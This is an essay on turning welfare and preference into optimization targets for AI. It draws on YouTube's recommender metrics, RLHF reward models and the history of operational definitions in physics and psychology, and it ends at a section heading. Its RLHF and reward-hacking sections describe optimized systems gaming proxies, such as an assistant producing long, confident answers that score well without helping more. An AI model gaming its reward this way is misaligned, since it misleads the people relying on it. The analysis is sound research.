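# Operational definitions of welfare and preference as targets for AI optimization

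## What it means to turn welfare into a number a system can maximize

An operational definition specifies a concept by a procedure for measuring it, as when a researcher defines intelligence as the score on a particular test. Designers of AI systems need such definitions because most AI works by optimization, searching for whatever scores highest on an objective function. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, describes this function as a method for calculating a single number that expresses how desirable a possible solution is. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person, and a preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Neither comes as a number, so someone has to pick a procedure that yields one, such as counting clicks or running a survey, and the system then maximizes the result.

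YouTube has published an account of how it changed the measure its recommendation system uses. In 2008 the site ranked videos by popularity. Later the system learned from clicks, but in 2011 staff saw that a click does not mean that anyone watched. For example, a viewer looking for footage of a Wimbledon match may click through one video after another of fans talking about it. In 2012 the company added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time was also flawed, because people don't always value the time they spend watching. One person who had spent over a decade building the system admits in the account to late nights watching random videos when that time could have gone to learning a language. So the company began to ask viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewers skip most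 surveys, so a model predicts the missing answers, and staff hold back some real answers to check the predictions. YouTube's current help page lists "Maximize long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of the system's two goals.

The held-back answers can be used to check how well the model predicts stars, but not whether a viewer who gives five stars is better off for having watched. YouTube acknowledges part of this problem. It says someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, and it overrides the score in such cases. A platform can hardly do without a target, though. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that a rule against false information gives a news recommender no guidance on what to select, and that anyone who wants a platform to stop optimizing for engagement (clicks, viewing time and other recorded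 behaviour) still has to name another target.

### Defining, giving evidence, serving as a target

A company can use a star rating to define viewer satisfaction or only to measure it. If it defines satisfaction as the rating, no rating can be wrong about satisfaction. This is operationalism, the physicist Percy Bridgman's doctrine that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). Engineers usually mean something more modest by operationalizing an idea. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with technology companies, uses the term to mean translating an abstract idea into something people can measure repeatedly, which doesn't require believing that the idea is nothing more than the measurement.

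The rating can also serve as fallible evidence of something else. Researchers use a well-known survey question this way, asking people how satisfied they are with life as a whole these days, from 0 to 10. According to Stray, the answers correlate with how people make major life decisions and are informative enough for evaluating policies. An analyst comparing two towns can tolerate a good deal of error in individual answers, since much of it will cancel out in the average.

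A measure has to meet a harder standard as a target than as evidence, because the system now picks its actions for their scores. It has to be accurate among the highest scores, in cases the system itself brings about, and not just on average over cases that would have arisen anyway. Suppose that minutes watched track value to the viewer in 95 videos out of 100, and that the other five are long, compulsive videos that people regret. Minutes watched are good evidence of value here, since someone who watched more probably got more out of it. But if a ranking system sorts the hundred videos by minutes watched, the five bad ones go to the top, where their errors no longer cancel out, and video makers have a reason to produce more like them. Goodhart's law is the common name for the observation that measures tend to fail when they are used as targets.

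### What there is to measure

According to Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person in itself, unlike things such as wealth, which are good only as a means. Their theories of well-being fall into three families.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham thought the value of an experience depended mainly on its duration and intensity, so a measure would have to track feelings over time, including any that come later, record their strength, and weigh the bad against the good on a scale that works for different people. There may be no single feeling to record. *Well-Being*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo as pleasures with no obvious common strand. Robert Nozick raised a deeper objection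 by imagining an experience machine that would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing that none of it was real. He thought that plugging in would be a big mistake. If he was right, even a perfect record of feelings would leave out part of welfare, and a system could maximize the record by supplying convincing substitutes for real activities. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from life when they value real activities for their own sake, and that this explains their reluctance to plug in.

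Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The wanted thing has to happen, whether or not it brings a feeling of fulfilment, so the would-be novelist on the machine has missed out. The view owes much of its influence to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and compare between people and turned to the preferences revealed by choices. Desire theorists disagree about which desires count. Derek Parfit imagined a drug, free and always available, that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. If every satisfied desire adds to the total, the addict does very well. Some philosophers therefore give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole. Others count the desires a person would have with full information. For example, a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood might turn down life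 as a cook or gardener because he has no conception of either. On this view, a measure would have to capture what people want and how strongly, whether they got it, and whether they would still want it if they knew more. A log of choices provides at most part of this information. Life-satisfaction surveys may also measure desire satisfaction, because a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that life-satisfaction theories are indistinguishable from the version of desire theory concerned with life as a whole.

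Objective list theories hold that several goods, such as friendship, knowledge and health, improve a life in ways that neither pleasure nor satisfied desire fully explains. A measure based on such a list would need an indicator for every important good. To combine the indicators into a single number, it would also need weights that set, for example, how much more friendship makes up for worse health. The OECD's Better Life Index includes indicators of this kind, such as life expectancy, air pollution, years in education and the quality of people's support networks, alongside a question about life satisfaction. Critics call list theories elitist because a list can count something as good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. One answer is a hybrid theory in which the goods count only when the person enjoys or wants them. Measuring welfare this way would require both the indicators and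 people's own reports.

The three families can disagree about the same evening. The late-night viewer may have enjoyed it but been tired the next morning, and may have learned none of the language they wanted, on the whole, to be learning. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* found that people were more likely to choose recommendations fitted to what they actually wanted, and enjoyed them more, but that recommendations fitted to what they ideally wanted left them feeling better off and more willing to pay for the service. Both sets of recommendations were based on people's preferences, but a designer who tracked only choices and enjoyment would have picked the set that users later judged worse for them.

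### How a system uses its target

A ranking system starts with a pool of candidate videos or posts. For each one, trained models predict whether a particular viewer would click on it, keep watching, like it or rate it highly. A formula combines these predictions into a score, and the system shows the viewer the highest-scoring candidates. The models are then trained further on what the viewer does. The weights in the formula determine how many extra minutes of viewing make up for one poor rating, so they imply a judgement about welfare even if the team doesn't think of them that way.

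Optimization pressure, meaning how hard a system searches for high scores, comes from the whole organisation, not just the algorithm. While YouTube was pursuing a target of a billion hours of daily watch time, its engineers looked for changes that would increase watch time by as little as 0.2 percent. They found around 150 in 2016 alone, according to an executive whom Stray quotes.

Chat assistants get a target from people's comparisons of answers, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and use these to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. Training the reward model usually means lowering −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the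 preferred answer's score, r₂ is the other answer's score, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. This quantity gets smaller as r₁ increases relative to r₂. Finally, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on tasks whose results a program can check.

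The reward model learns which answers people picked in a labelling session, not how the advice worked out for someone a month later. Lambert describes the score as a proxy, a measurable stand-in that at best correlates with how good the assistant is in use. If training optimizes the score too hard, the assistant may learn to write long, confident-sounding answers that score well but help no more than before. Typically, the reward score keeps rising while quality, as measured by other tests, peaks and then declines. To limit this, developers add a penalty, so the system maximizes r − λD, where r is the reward model's score, D measures how far the assistant's answers have drifted from those of the model it started as, and λ sets how heavily that drift is penalized.

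Companies also choose measures of success for the product as a whole. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) ranks whether users leave "having done what you came for" above time spent or clicks, and adds that the company tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are fair evidence that people find a product useful, but as a target they would have the same weakness as in Parfit's drug example, because dependence also brings people back.

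### "Well enough to optimize"

Turning welfare into a target thus takes several steps. The designer decides whether to measure feelings, satisfied preferences, a list of goods or something narrower, and then chooses who answers which question and when, or which behaviour stands in for an answer. The results need to be checked against other evidence of welfare, because a high rating may reflect politeness or good weather. A measure can pass this test and still fail under optimization, so the designer also has to find out what happens to people when a system works hard to raise the score. The designer can then decide whether to use the measure as the sole target, as one of several, or only as a figure that staff monitor. Stray proposes a similar process for companies, but it begins by involving the community that the system affects.

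A measure is good enough to optimize if raising the score keeps raising welfare over the range of outcomes that the system can reach. The wider that range, the harder this condition is to meet. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies a stricter condition, calling a proxy unhackable if increasing it can never lower the true reward. A proxy fails this condition if there are two policies (ways of behaving) π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals of the proxy reward and the true reward.

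Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic (proxy 1, true value 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or does not. The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic, with certainty, then gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 1, while cleaning the kitchen with certainty and the attic nine times in ten gives 0.9 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all policies, including those that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two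 rewards is the same for every policy. With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

No measure of welfare will rank every possible outcome correctly, so every measure fails the strict condition. Skalse and colleagues call their own definitions conservative and leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimization. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) sets a less strict condition. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the system's starting behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it does worse on the true reward than the policy the system started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this as J(π\*) < J(π_ref).

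Laidlaw's test sets too low a bar for a system meant to serve people's welfare. Suppose welfare is 50 when training starts, rises to 70, and then falls to 55 while the score keeps climbing. The measure passes the test because 55 is more than 50. Yet training past the peak made people worse off, and someone watching only the score would have seen steady improvement. If welfare must keep rising with the score, the measure is good enough only up to the peak. It could work for an assistant that a strong drift penalty keeps close to its starting point, but fail for a stronger system, or for the same assistant with a weaker penalty, that can push the score past that peak.

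## Operational definitions in physics and why they were given up

Percy Bridgman's doctrine grew partly out of trouble measuring pressure in his own experiments. He spent his career at Harvard studying matter under high pressure, and won the Nobel Prize for this work in 1946. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every known gauge broke down at those pressures. As he broke his own records, he had to keep finding new ways to measure the pressure he had reached.

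*Percy Williams Bridgman* (Kemble and Birch, 1970) describes the gauges Bridgman built. His free-piston gauge balanced the pressure of a fluid against a known force on a piston, and by 1911 it worked up to 13,000 kilograms per square centimetre, more than 12,000 times atmospheric pressure. He used it to calibrate a coil of manganin, an alloy whose electrical resistance changes almost in proportion to pressure. The coil was more convenient because it fitted inside a leak-free vessel. In a later paper, quoted in *High-Pressure Calibration* (Decker, Bassett and colleagues, 1972), Bridgman explained that going higher was difficult because the fluid was becoming so thick that the force needed to turn the piston could break it. The apparatus was also changing shape, and the theory of elasticity he needed to correct for this was ceasing to apply.

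Einstein's special theory of relativity was the other influence. Einstein had asked how anyone could tell that two events in different places happened at the same time. One way is to send a flash of light from each event to the point midway between them and see whether the flashes arrive together. Observers moving relative to each other can follow this procedure correctly and get different answers. Earlier physicists had assumed that simultaneity depended on the two events alone. Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, argued that they could have seen the problem before any new experiment by asking how they would check for simultaneity. Newton had defined absolute time as flowing evenly without regard to anything external, but every procedure measures time relative to something external. Bridgman concluded that absolute time was meaningless, not just absent from nature. He hoped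 that if physicists defined their concepts by operations, no discovery would again force such a revolution on them.

### One word for several lengths

Bridgman's main example was length. To measure a house lot, you lay a rod along it end to end and count how many times it fits, keeping the rod at a standard temperature or correcting for the difference. To measure a large piece of land, a surveyor uses a tape for only one base line, sights distant points from both ends, and calculates the other distances from the angles. This method assumes that light travels in straight lines and that its paths obey Euclid's geometry. Astronomers can find the distance to the moon by timing a light signal there and back. A signal would take too long to return from a remote star, so they estimate its distance from properties such as its brightness and spectrum.

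Very small lengths raise a further difficulty. Physicists in the 1920s gave the diameter of an electron as about 10⁻¹³ cm, which they calculated from the equations of electrodynamics. They could not test whether those equations hold at that scale, because they had no other way to measure lengths that small. Bridgman called this a vicious circle.

Bridgman concluded from these cases that different sets of operations give different concepts. Length measured with a rod ("tactual" length) and length measured with beams of light, as surveyors do ("optical" length), should therefore strictly have different names. Physicists may use one word for both because the two methods give the same number, within experimental error, wherever both are possible. But Bridgman regarded this as a convenience, and warned that more accurate measurements might one day show that the methods give different results in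 less familiar cases.

### Why the doctrine failed

The philosopher L. J. Russell saw a problem within a year, and Green (1992) reports his argument in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*. Suppose a surveyor gets 37 metres with a tape and 37 metres by triangulation. If the two methods measure different things, the match has no more significance than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler on their chest both reading 37. The same goes for two rulers, or for one ruler on different days. Bridgman could answer that the agreement is an experimental finding that justifies the shared name, but this doesn't explain why a surveyor who got 37 and 41 would look for a mistake. The surveyor would look for one because the land has only one width for both methods to measure. According to Schlesinger (1967), in *Operationalism*, Russell also noticed that scientists call some operations better than others.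 They can only mean better at measuring something that exists apart from the operations.

Donald Gillies, a philosopher of science, argued in 1972 that if a procedure defines a concept, there is no point in asking whether the procedure is valid, because it is valid automatically. Bridgman calibrated his gauges by the pressure at which mercury melts at 0°C, which he put at 7,640 kilograms per square centimetre. Researchers with better apparatus later got about 7,716. Kemble and Birch describe the difference as a possible error of 1 percent, which would affect every measurement he made with the manganin gauge. If pressure had meant the result of his procedure, 7,640 would have been correct by definition, and physicists could not have corrected it. Physicists do settle some things by convention, as when they defined the metre by a bar in Paris, but that convention only fixed the size of the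 unit. It didn't guarantee that anyone's way of comparing a table with the bar was accurate.

The physicist R. B. Lindsay and the philosopher Carl Hempel objected that Bridgman's rule would break science up into endless separate concepts, whereas physics aims to describe nature with a few concepts connected by general laws. For example, a mercury thermometer relies on the law that bodies expand as they get hotter, and a platinum one on the law that electrical resistance changes with temperature. The two laws are about the same quantity only if "temperature" means the same thing in both. Schlesinger argues that each instrument captures only part of the concept. Hempel added that physicists often revise the original measuring procedure as their laws improve, which they couldn't do if the procedure were the concept. Bridgman didn't deny that two methods might measure one thing, but he wanted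 physicists to show it instead of assuming it, which is still a reasonable demand.

Some useful concepts have no measuring procedure of their own. In 1949 Bridgman complained that Einstein had abandoned the operational approach in general relativity, his theory of gravity. Einstein replied that a physical theory only has to imply some testable assertions. No theory had ever allowed physicists to test all its assertions separately, he said, and none could. Bridgman had little ground for disagreeing, because in 1927 he had himself accepted the concept of stress inside a solid body, which is connected only indirectly with anything physicists do in a laboratory. Lindsay pointed out that once Bridgman allowed such connections, his position was the same as Einstein's.

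It was also unclear what counted as an operation. Measuring a house lot with a rod involves counting, which is a mental act, and Bridgman also allowed "paper-and-pencil" operations such as calculations. Henry Margenau, a physicist at Yale, argued that this left him with a dilemma. If operations include whatever people do on paper or in their heads, nearly every concept has one and the requirement is trivial, but if only laboratory procedures count, the requirement is too restrictive because it excludes much of theoretical physics. Bridgman never resolved this dilemma, and he admitted in the 1950s that he hadn't really analysed what makes an operation suitable.

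By 1938 Bridgman had given up the strong claim that meanings are synonymous with operations, writing that it was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". At a symposium in 1953 he said that he had "created a Frankenstein" and that he abhorred the word "operationalism" because it seemed to imply a dogma. He had only meant to recommend the habit of analysing science in terms of what people do. The logical positivists, who tied meaning to observation and had at first endorsed many of his ideas, also dropped the doctrine. Green explains that they came to think scientific terms have to stay partly open in meaning, because otherwise scientists would have nothing left to discover.

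### What survived

Operationalism therefore failed as a theory of meaning, because a concept can mean more than any procedure for measuring it and can be useful without having a procedure of its own. The habit of asking how people measure a quantity survived. Schlesinger reports the complaint that advising scientists to ask this is a platitude, since they would have rejected a theory with no bearing on observation anyway. The advice is less of a platitude for well-being, because a company can easily say that its product improves people's lives without saying how it would know.

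Bridgman's warning about overlap also survived. Two methods may agree wherever both have been tried, but this doesn't justify trusting them outside that range. *Pressure Calibration to 100 kbar Based on the Compression of NaCl* (Jeffery, Barnett and colleagues, 1966) describes an example from his own measurements. Bridgman used one apparatus to study changes in volume and another to study changes in electrical resistance, and calculated the pressure in each by dividing force by area. He made the two scales agree below 30 kilobars (a kilobar is about a thousand atmospheres), but they diverged above that. Barium changed abruptly at 59 kilobars in the volume apparatus and at 78 in the resistance apparatus.

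Other researchers suspected that this was a single change. Barnett and two colleagues confirmed it by measuring the volume and resistance of barium simultaneously. Physicists came to attribute the discrepancy to the resistance scale, because nobody knew how pressure was distributed inside the device used to measure resistance. The volume scale became the standard, but it also had errors. Jeffery and colleagues embedded barium in table salt, used x-rays to measure how much the salt's crystal structure had shrunk, and calculated the pressure from a theory of how salt compresses. They put the change in barium at 53.3 kilobars rather than the volume scale's 59. The gap was wider for a change in bismuth at higher pressure, which the new method put at 73.8 kilobars and the volume scale at 88.

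The episode supports Bridgman's warning, because the scales' agreement where he had matched them was little evidence of how they would behave at higher pressures. But it counts against his theory of meaning. If each scale had defined its own kind of pressure, the figures 59 and 78 would not have conflicted, and nobody would have had a reason to look for the error.

The same caution applies to measures of welfare. Agreement between viewers' star ratings of ordinary videos and what they say about those videos a month later is only weak evidence that the two will agree for videos that a system chose from millions for their high predicted ratings.

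### Temperature and welfare

People can extend and correct a measure without first agreeing on a definition of what it measures. The philosopher Hasok Chang, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on operationalism, gives an example from the history of temperature. Josiah Wedgwood, an eighteenth-century English potter, wanted to know how hot his kilns were, but mercury boils and glass melts at those temperatures. Clay shrinks when it gets very hot, so he made a scale based on its shrinkage, which started at red heat and assumed that the shrinkage was proportional to temperature. At first his scale had no connection with ordinary thermometers. When people asked for Fahrenheit equivalents, he linked the two scales through the expansion of silver, which he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. This gave a temperature of 21,877°F for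 his air furnace.

Nobody had a trustworthy thermometer for such heat, or an agreed theoretical definition of temperature, but the chemist John Frederic Daniell could still tell that Wedgwood's scale was wrong. It put the melting point of silver at about 4,700°F, more than four times its figure for red heat. Chemists who had ruined silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, and the little extra fuel and draught this took could not account for such a large rise. (Silver in fact melts at about 1,760°F.) Daniell was relying on rough knowledge that people had without any thermometer, such as that burning more fuel produces more heat, and that a crucible on a steady fire gets steadily hotter up to some limit. Scientists used similar knowledge to extend temperature measurement below the freezing point of mercury.

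Welfare researchers also have some of the prior knowledge that helped Daniell. Long before surveys existed, people knew that severe pain, hunger and bereavement usually make a life worse, and they would distrust a measure that implied otherwise. Researchers can therefore start improving measures of welfare before philosophers agree on what welfare is. But this rough knowledge covers large harms better than the small decisions a recommender system makes. Chemists had often seen silver melt, but nobody has comparable experience of whether one more tennis video leaves a viewer better off.

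Welfare also has several independent measures, such as choices, ratings and health, but it is hard to know what to conclude when they disagree. If a mercury thermometer and a platinum one give different readings in the same bath, at least one of them is wrong about the temperature. But if someone chooses to watch videos until 2 a.m. and regrets it the next day, both measures may be accurate, with the choice reflecting what the person enjoyed and the regret reflecting what they want from life as a whole. Bridgman assumed that different methods measure different things until someone shows otherwise, and this assumption suits welfare better than it suited length.

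Physicists could also rely on fixed points, which are events that happen at the same value in any laboratory. Decker and colleagues cite an experiment on mercury at 0°C, under a pressure of about 7,569 bar, in which a change of 0.1 bar either way switched the mercury between freezing and melting. A laboratory can therefore check its gauge by recreating this pressure. Researchers know of no event that brings everyone to the same level of welfare, so they can't check in this way whether two people who both rate their lives 7 out of 10 are equally well off. People's choices and ratings can also change once a company starts trying to raise them, whereas mercury's freezing pressure doesn't change when laboratories adopt it as a standard.

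## Operational definitions in psychology and why they failed

Psychologists took up operational definitions more eagerly than physicists did, and they did so to defend the idea that a scientist could measure intelligence, hunger or purpose at all. Defining each by a procedure seemed to show that it could be measured. Bridgman had no such need in physics, since nobody doubted that length could be measured. Anyone who wants to measure welfare faces the same doubt the psychologists did, so psychology is a closer precedent than physics.

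### Intelligence as what the tests test

US Army psychologists had tested recruits during the First World War, and many Americans were alarmed to learn that the average "mental age" was about fourteen. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Lippmann (1922) warned that numerical results made it easy to mistake an intelligence test for a measure like a ruler. He wrote that the test was a different sort of measure, because length and weight were qualities people had learned to isolate, whether in soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules.

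A few months later, the same magazine published *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), in which the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring declared that "intelligence is what the tests test". He called this a narrow definition and offered it as a starting point for psychologists to extend after further research. He based it on the observation that people's scores on a test differ widely and change little when they retake it, and that a second test shows roughly the same differences between them.

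Boring soon went beyond his definition. An intelligence test combined smaller tests, such as arithmetic, and he supposed that each drew partly on a special ability and partly on a "common factor". Adding up the scores was supposed to cancel out the special abilities and leave the common factor, which he compared to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. This was a hypothesis about something behind the scores, so it could be wrong, unlike his original definition.

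Some critics complained that intelligence tests were unfair to people who work slowly but accurately. Boring replied that if intelligence is like power, slow people have less of it. He knew that the army had competent surgeons with low scores, and concluded that they must have become competent relatively late, but he gave no evidence of when any of them had. The surgeons' low scores could also have been a sign that the tests were missing something.

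### Making hidden entities respectable

In 1934 Boring discussed Bridgman's book in a graduate seminar. Two students, Douglas McGregor and Stanley Smith Stevens, then wrote papers arguing that all measurement reduces to discrimination, the ability to tell things apart. Verhaegh's *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* quotes McGregor's example of an object that is 10 centimetres long because an observer can detect no difference between it and 10 centimetres of the scale. If that is all measurement is, a person comparing the loudness of two tones is doing the same kind of thing as a physicist reading a gauge. Stevens promised a "revolution that will put an end to the possibility of revolutions", though Boring's comments on the drafts show that Boring came up with the phrase.

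Bridgman called Stevens's version of his ideas "just plain twisted". It included a procedure for settling disagreements between observers. According to Green, if two observers can't agree on whether a man is angry, Stevens would have them ask whether he is violent, then whether his movements are swift and sudden, and finally whether they can see him move at all. The observers will agree more at each step but learn less about anger, since a man can be furious and sit still. A platform does the same when it records whether someone clicked because it can't measure whether they were glad they did.

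Edward Tolman at Berkeley and Clark Hull at Yale moved even further from Bridgman. He had wanted operations to replace unobservable entities such as Newton's absolute time, but they wanted to keep theirs, such as demand and drive, and make them respectable by attaching an operation to each. Tolman called these entities intervening variables because they come between something the experimenter controls, such as hours without food, and what the animal does. Green says Tolman turned operationism, the psychologists' name for Bridgman's doctrine, "inside-out". Hull even wrote in 1943 that the moral of Bridgman's book was that scientists never observe intervening variables directly and have to infer them. But Bridgman never used the term, as Green points out, and if a concept is nothing more than its operations, there is nothing further to infer.

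B. F. Skinner, another Harvard psychologist, stayed closer to Bridgman. As a graduate student he measured how much a hungry rat eats over two hours, and found that the amount N eaten by time t follows N = Ktⁿ, where K and n are constants. The exponent n stayed between 0.67 and 0.71 across different rats and sizes of food. The equation predicts eating but has no term for hunger, and Skinner thought psychology could do without the word. His position is consistent, but it gives up any claim about what the rat wants. A company could likewise predict clicks and drop all talk of satisfaction, but it would then have no grounds for saying its product was good for anyone.

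### The rat's demand for food

In the mid-1930s, Tolman described a measure of a rat's demand for food, an early attempt to define a desire by behaviour. He proposed to keep food from a rat for a given number of hours, then count how many times it would run across an electrified grid to get food within a fixed period. Repeating this for different numbers of hours would give a curve of crossings against hours without food. He defined the demand for food of a rat that had not eaten for, say, 24 hours as the height of the curve at that point. Tolman thought experimenters could then look up this value for rats in quite different situations, where the demand might not show in any simple way.

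The number of crossings rose until the rats had gone 48 hours without food, stayed at about the same level until 96 hours, and then fell. If the crossings measure hunger, a rat is no hungrier after 96 hours without food than after 48, and after 96 hours it becomes less hungry even though it still hasn't eaten. Green calls this nonsense. He thinks the rat reaches the limit of its running ability at 48 hours and is growing weak by 96.

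The score therefore depended on the rat's strength and its tolerance of shocks as well as on its need for food. During the first two days, its need for food presumably changed most, so the score reflected that need. Later the rat's strength began to fail, and the score reflected that instead. A researcher can't detect this switch from the number of crossings alone and has to know something about hunger from another source.

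A starving rat could conceivably feel less hungry after four days, and an experimenter could test this by putting food within its reach and seeing how much it eats. But if demand for food is by definition the number of crossings, there is nothing to test. Tolman had a second operational definition of hunger, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as "time since last feeding". The two measures rise together for 48 hours and move in opposite directions after 96. As with Bridgman's two pressure scales, they conflict only if both are meant to measure the same thing.

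The fault would be much more serious if someone used the score as a target. Suppose an automatic feeder had to keep rats' hunger low, as measured by crossings. It could feed them, or it could withhold food until they were too weak to cross the grid. A feeder that tested only short delays would learn to feed the rats, because each extra hour without food raises the score for the first two days. A feeder that could test longer delays would find that starving the rats also lowers the score, which reaches zero when they die.

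Tolman never believed that hunger subsides after four days. In 1959 he admitted that his intervening variables had come mainly from "my own phenomenology", meaning his own experience. He knew what hunger was like before he built a grid, and he used that knowledge, as everyone else does, to judge how far to trust the curve. Hull's theory did no better. The psychologist Sigmund Koch, once an enthusiast for operational definitions, concluded in 1954 that Hull had not tied his variables securely to observations even by his own standards.

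### The 1945 symposium

By 1945 psychologists disagreed so much about operationism that the *Psychological Review* held a symposium on it, which Boring organized. The editor sent eleven questions to Boring, Bridgman, Skinner, the philosopher Herbert Feigl, and the psychologists Carroll Pratt and Harold Israel. The journal had invited Israel as a critic. The table uses Green's summary of their answers to five of the questions. A construct is a quantity, such as intelligence, that researchers infer because they can't observe it directly.

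| Question | Boring | Bridgman | Feigl | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can two different operations define the same construct? | Only when someone has established that they are equivalent | It is never safe to assume so | Empirical laws tell us when they are equivalent | Israel: never. Skinner: only if they result in the same response |
| Can experience have an operational definition? | Yes | Only experiment can answer this | No | Pratt: no |
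| Are some operations better than others? | Yes | Some are more useful | Apparently yes | Israel: "operation" is itself ill-defined |
| Must every legitimate scientific definition be operational? | Yes | Yes | No | Skinner: yes |
| If a test defines its construct, how can anyone improve the test? | By showing that it is equivalent to something else | The test only starts a process of "spiral approximation" | The test only starts a long labour of adjustment and redefinition | No answer |

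Bridgman and Boring were furthest apart on private experience. Boring held that science does not consider private data. Bridgman thought that the most important part of science was private, and that treating the pain of a toothache as equivalent to wincing and moaning went against the whole spirit of his approach. Skinner wrote that his toothache was "just as physical as my typewriter", though not public, and that a scientist could study how people learn to use words for such things. In *The operational analysis of psychological terms*, Skinner (1945) judged that operationism's main contributions had been negative. In an extract in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, he adds that psychology had never needed to redefine subjective concepts. Boring nevertheless said that the symposium had strengthened his faith in operationism, because of the "essential agreement"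 among the contributors.

The most damaging question for strict operational definitions was how a test could be improved. Psychologists regularly revised their tests and believed the new versions were better. But if intelligence is whatever a test measures, a revised test measures something different and can't be a better measure of the same thing. All three men who answered the question avoided this conclusion by giving up the strict definition. Boring's answer requires something other than the test for the test to be equivalent to, Bridgman's talk of approximation requires something to approximate, and Feigl's long process of adjustment makes sense only if the first definition could be wrong. Physicists faced the same problem when they corrected Bridgman's figure for the pressure at which mercury melts, but they had agreed laws and repeatable fixed points to guide them. Psychologists had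 much less to check their tests against, so they were more tempted to rely on the tests alone.

When YouTube changed its target from clicks to watch time, staff could see the change as progress only because they already had some idea of what it is for a viewer to get something out of a video, and could tell that clicks didn't measure it well. If viewer satisfaction had meant clicks, watch time would have measured something else. Anyone who hopes to replace star ratings with something better must also already have some idea of what the ratings should measure.

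### Provisional definitions and converging operations

Operational definitions remained in use despite these objections. Green took 20 textbooks on research design more or less blindly from the shelves of two university libraries. He found that 19 treated operational definitions as central to good science, and that 17 of those paid little or no attention to the problems. He doesn't present this as a rigorous survey, but it suggests that psychologists kept the practice without the doctrine, perhaps because the practice was useful.

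The philosopher Uljana Feest defends it on these grounds. In her view, Stevens, Tolman and Hull used operational definitions as provisional tools for studying things they didn't yet understand, and never believed that a concept was nothing but its measure. Interviewed by Sutton (2025) in *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, she gives the example of implicit memory, in which past experience affects what people do without their consciously remembering it. Researchers noticed that under some conditions people did badly on ordinary tests of recall and recognition but well on priming tests, which detect such effects. They inferred a distinct kind of memory, and at first identified it as whatever priming tests measured. This definition gave them something to investigate, and such investigations can lead to new measures and a fuller concept.

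Feest's reading fits much of what Tolman did. Tolman accepted that hunger was a subjective feeling, and it wasn't the main object of his research. He mostly needed to control how hungry his rats were while he studied how they solved problems. The hours since each rat was last fed were enough for this, because the measure only had to keep the rats roughly alike over a modest range. Green and Feest largely agree about what Tolman was doing, but Green sees it as a muddle and Feest sees it as ordinary research. Feest seems to explain better why the work was worth doing. Green is right, though, that this approach brings back the difficulty Bridgman had tried to remove. If blood pressure is only a symptom of anger, the best measure of anger is the one that correlates most closely with anger itself, and nobody has a separate measurement of anger itself to compare it with.

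Feest's defence also depends on researchers being free to change their definitions. A provisional definition does little harm in a laboratory, where the next experiment may lead someone to revise it. Once a company trains a system to maximize a score based on such a definition, the system keeps optimizing for that definition until somebody intervenes.

In 1956 the psychologists Garner, Hake and Eriksen proposed converging operations, which partly answer Green's difficulty. Researchers measure the same thing in several ways, especially when they can't observe it directly, and check whether the results agree. Some later psychologists argued that this rescued operationism. In *Operationism again*, Green replies with Russell's old objection to Bridgman that if each operation defines its own concept, there is nothing for the operations to converge on. He still recommends the practice to experimenters.

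The method would have exposed the problem with the grid if it had been used on Tolman's rats. An experimenter could also record how much the rats eat when they can reach food without crossing the grid, and how readily they cross it for other rewards. If starved rats still ate greedily but no longer crossed for any reward, weakness would explain their behavior much better than contentment.

How far agreement between measures supports a conclusion depends on which measures are chosen. Suppose the experimenter had instead added running speed in a maze and the number of times a rat pressed a stiff lever. Both would probably have fallen after 96 hours along with the crossings, because all three take strength, and the agreement would have made the wrong conclusion look better supported. Boring's common factor has the same weakness. He took it to be intelligence because very different tests shared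 it, but he also reported that most of the tests were timed, so some of what they shared may have been speed. Clicks, watch time and return visits can agree for a similar reason, since all three rise both when a viewer enjoys a service and when the viewer has trouble stopping using it.

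## Defining preference by what people choose

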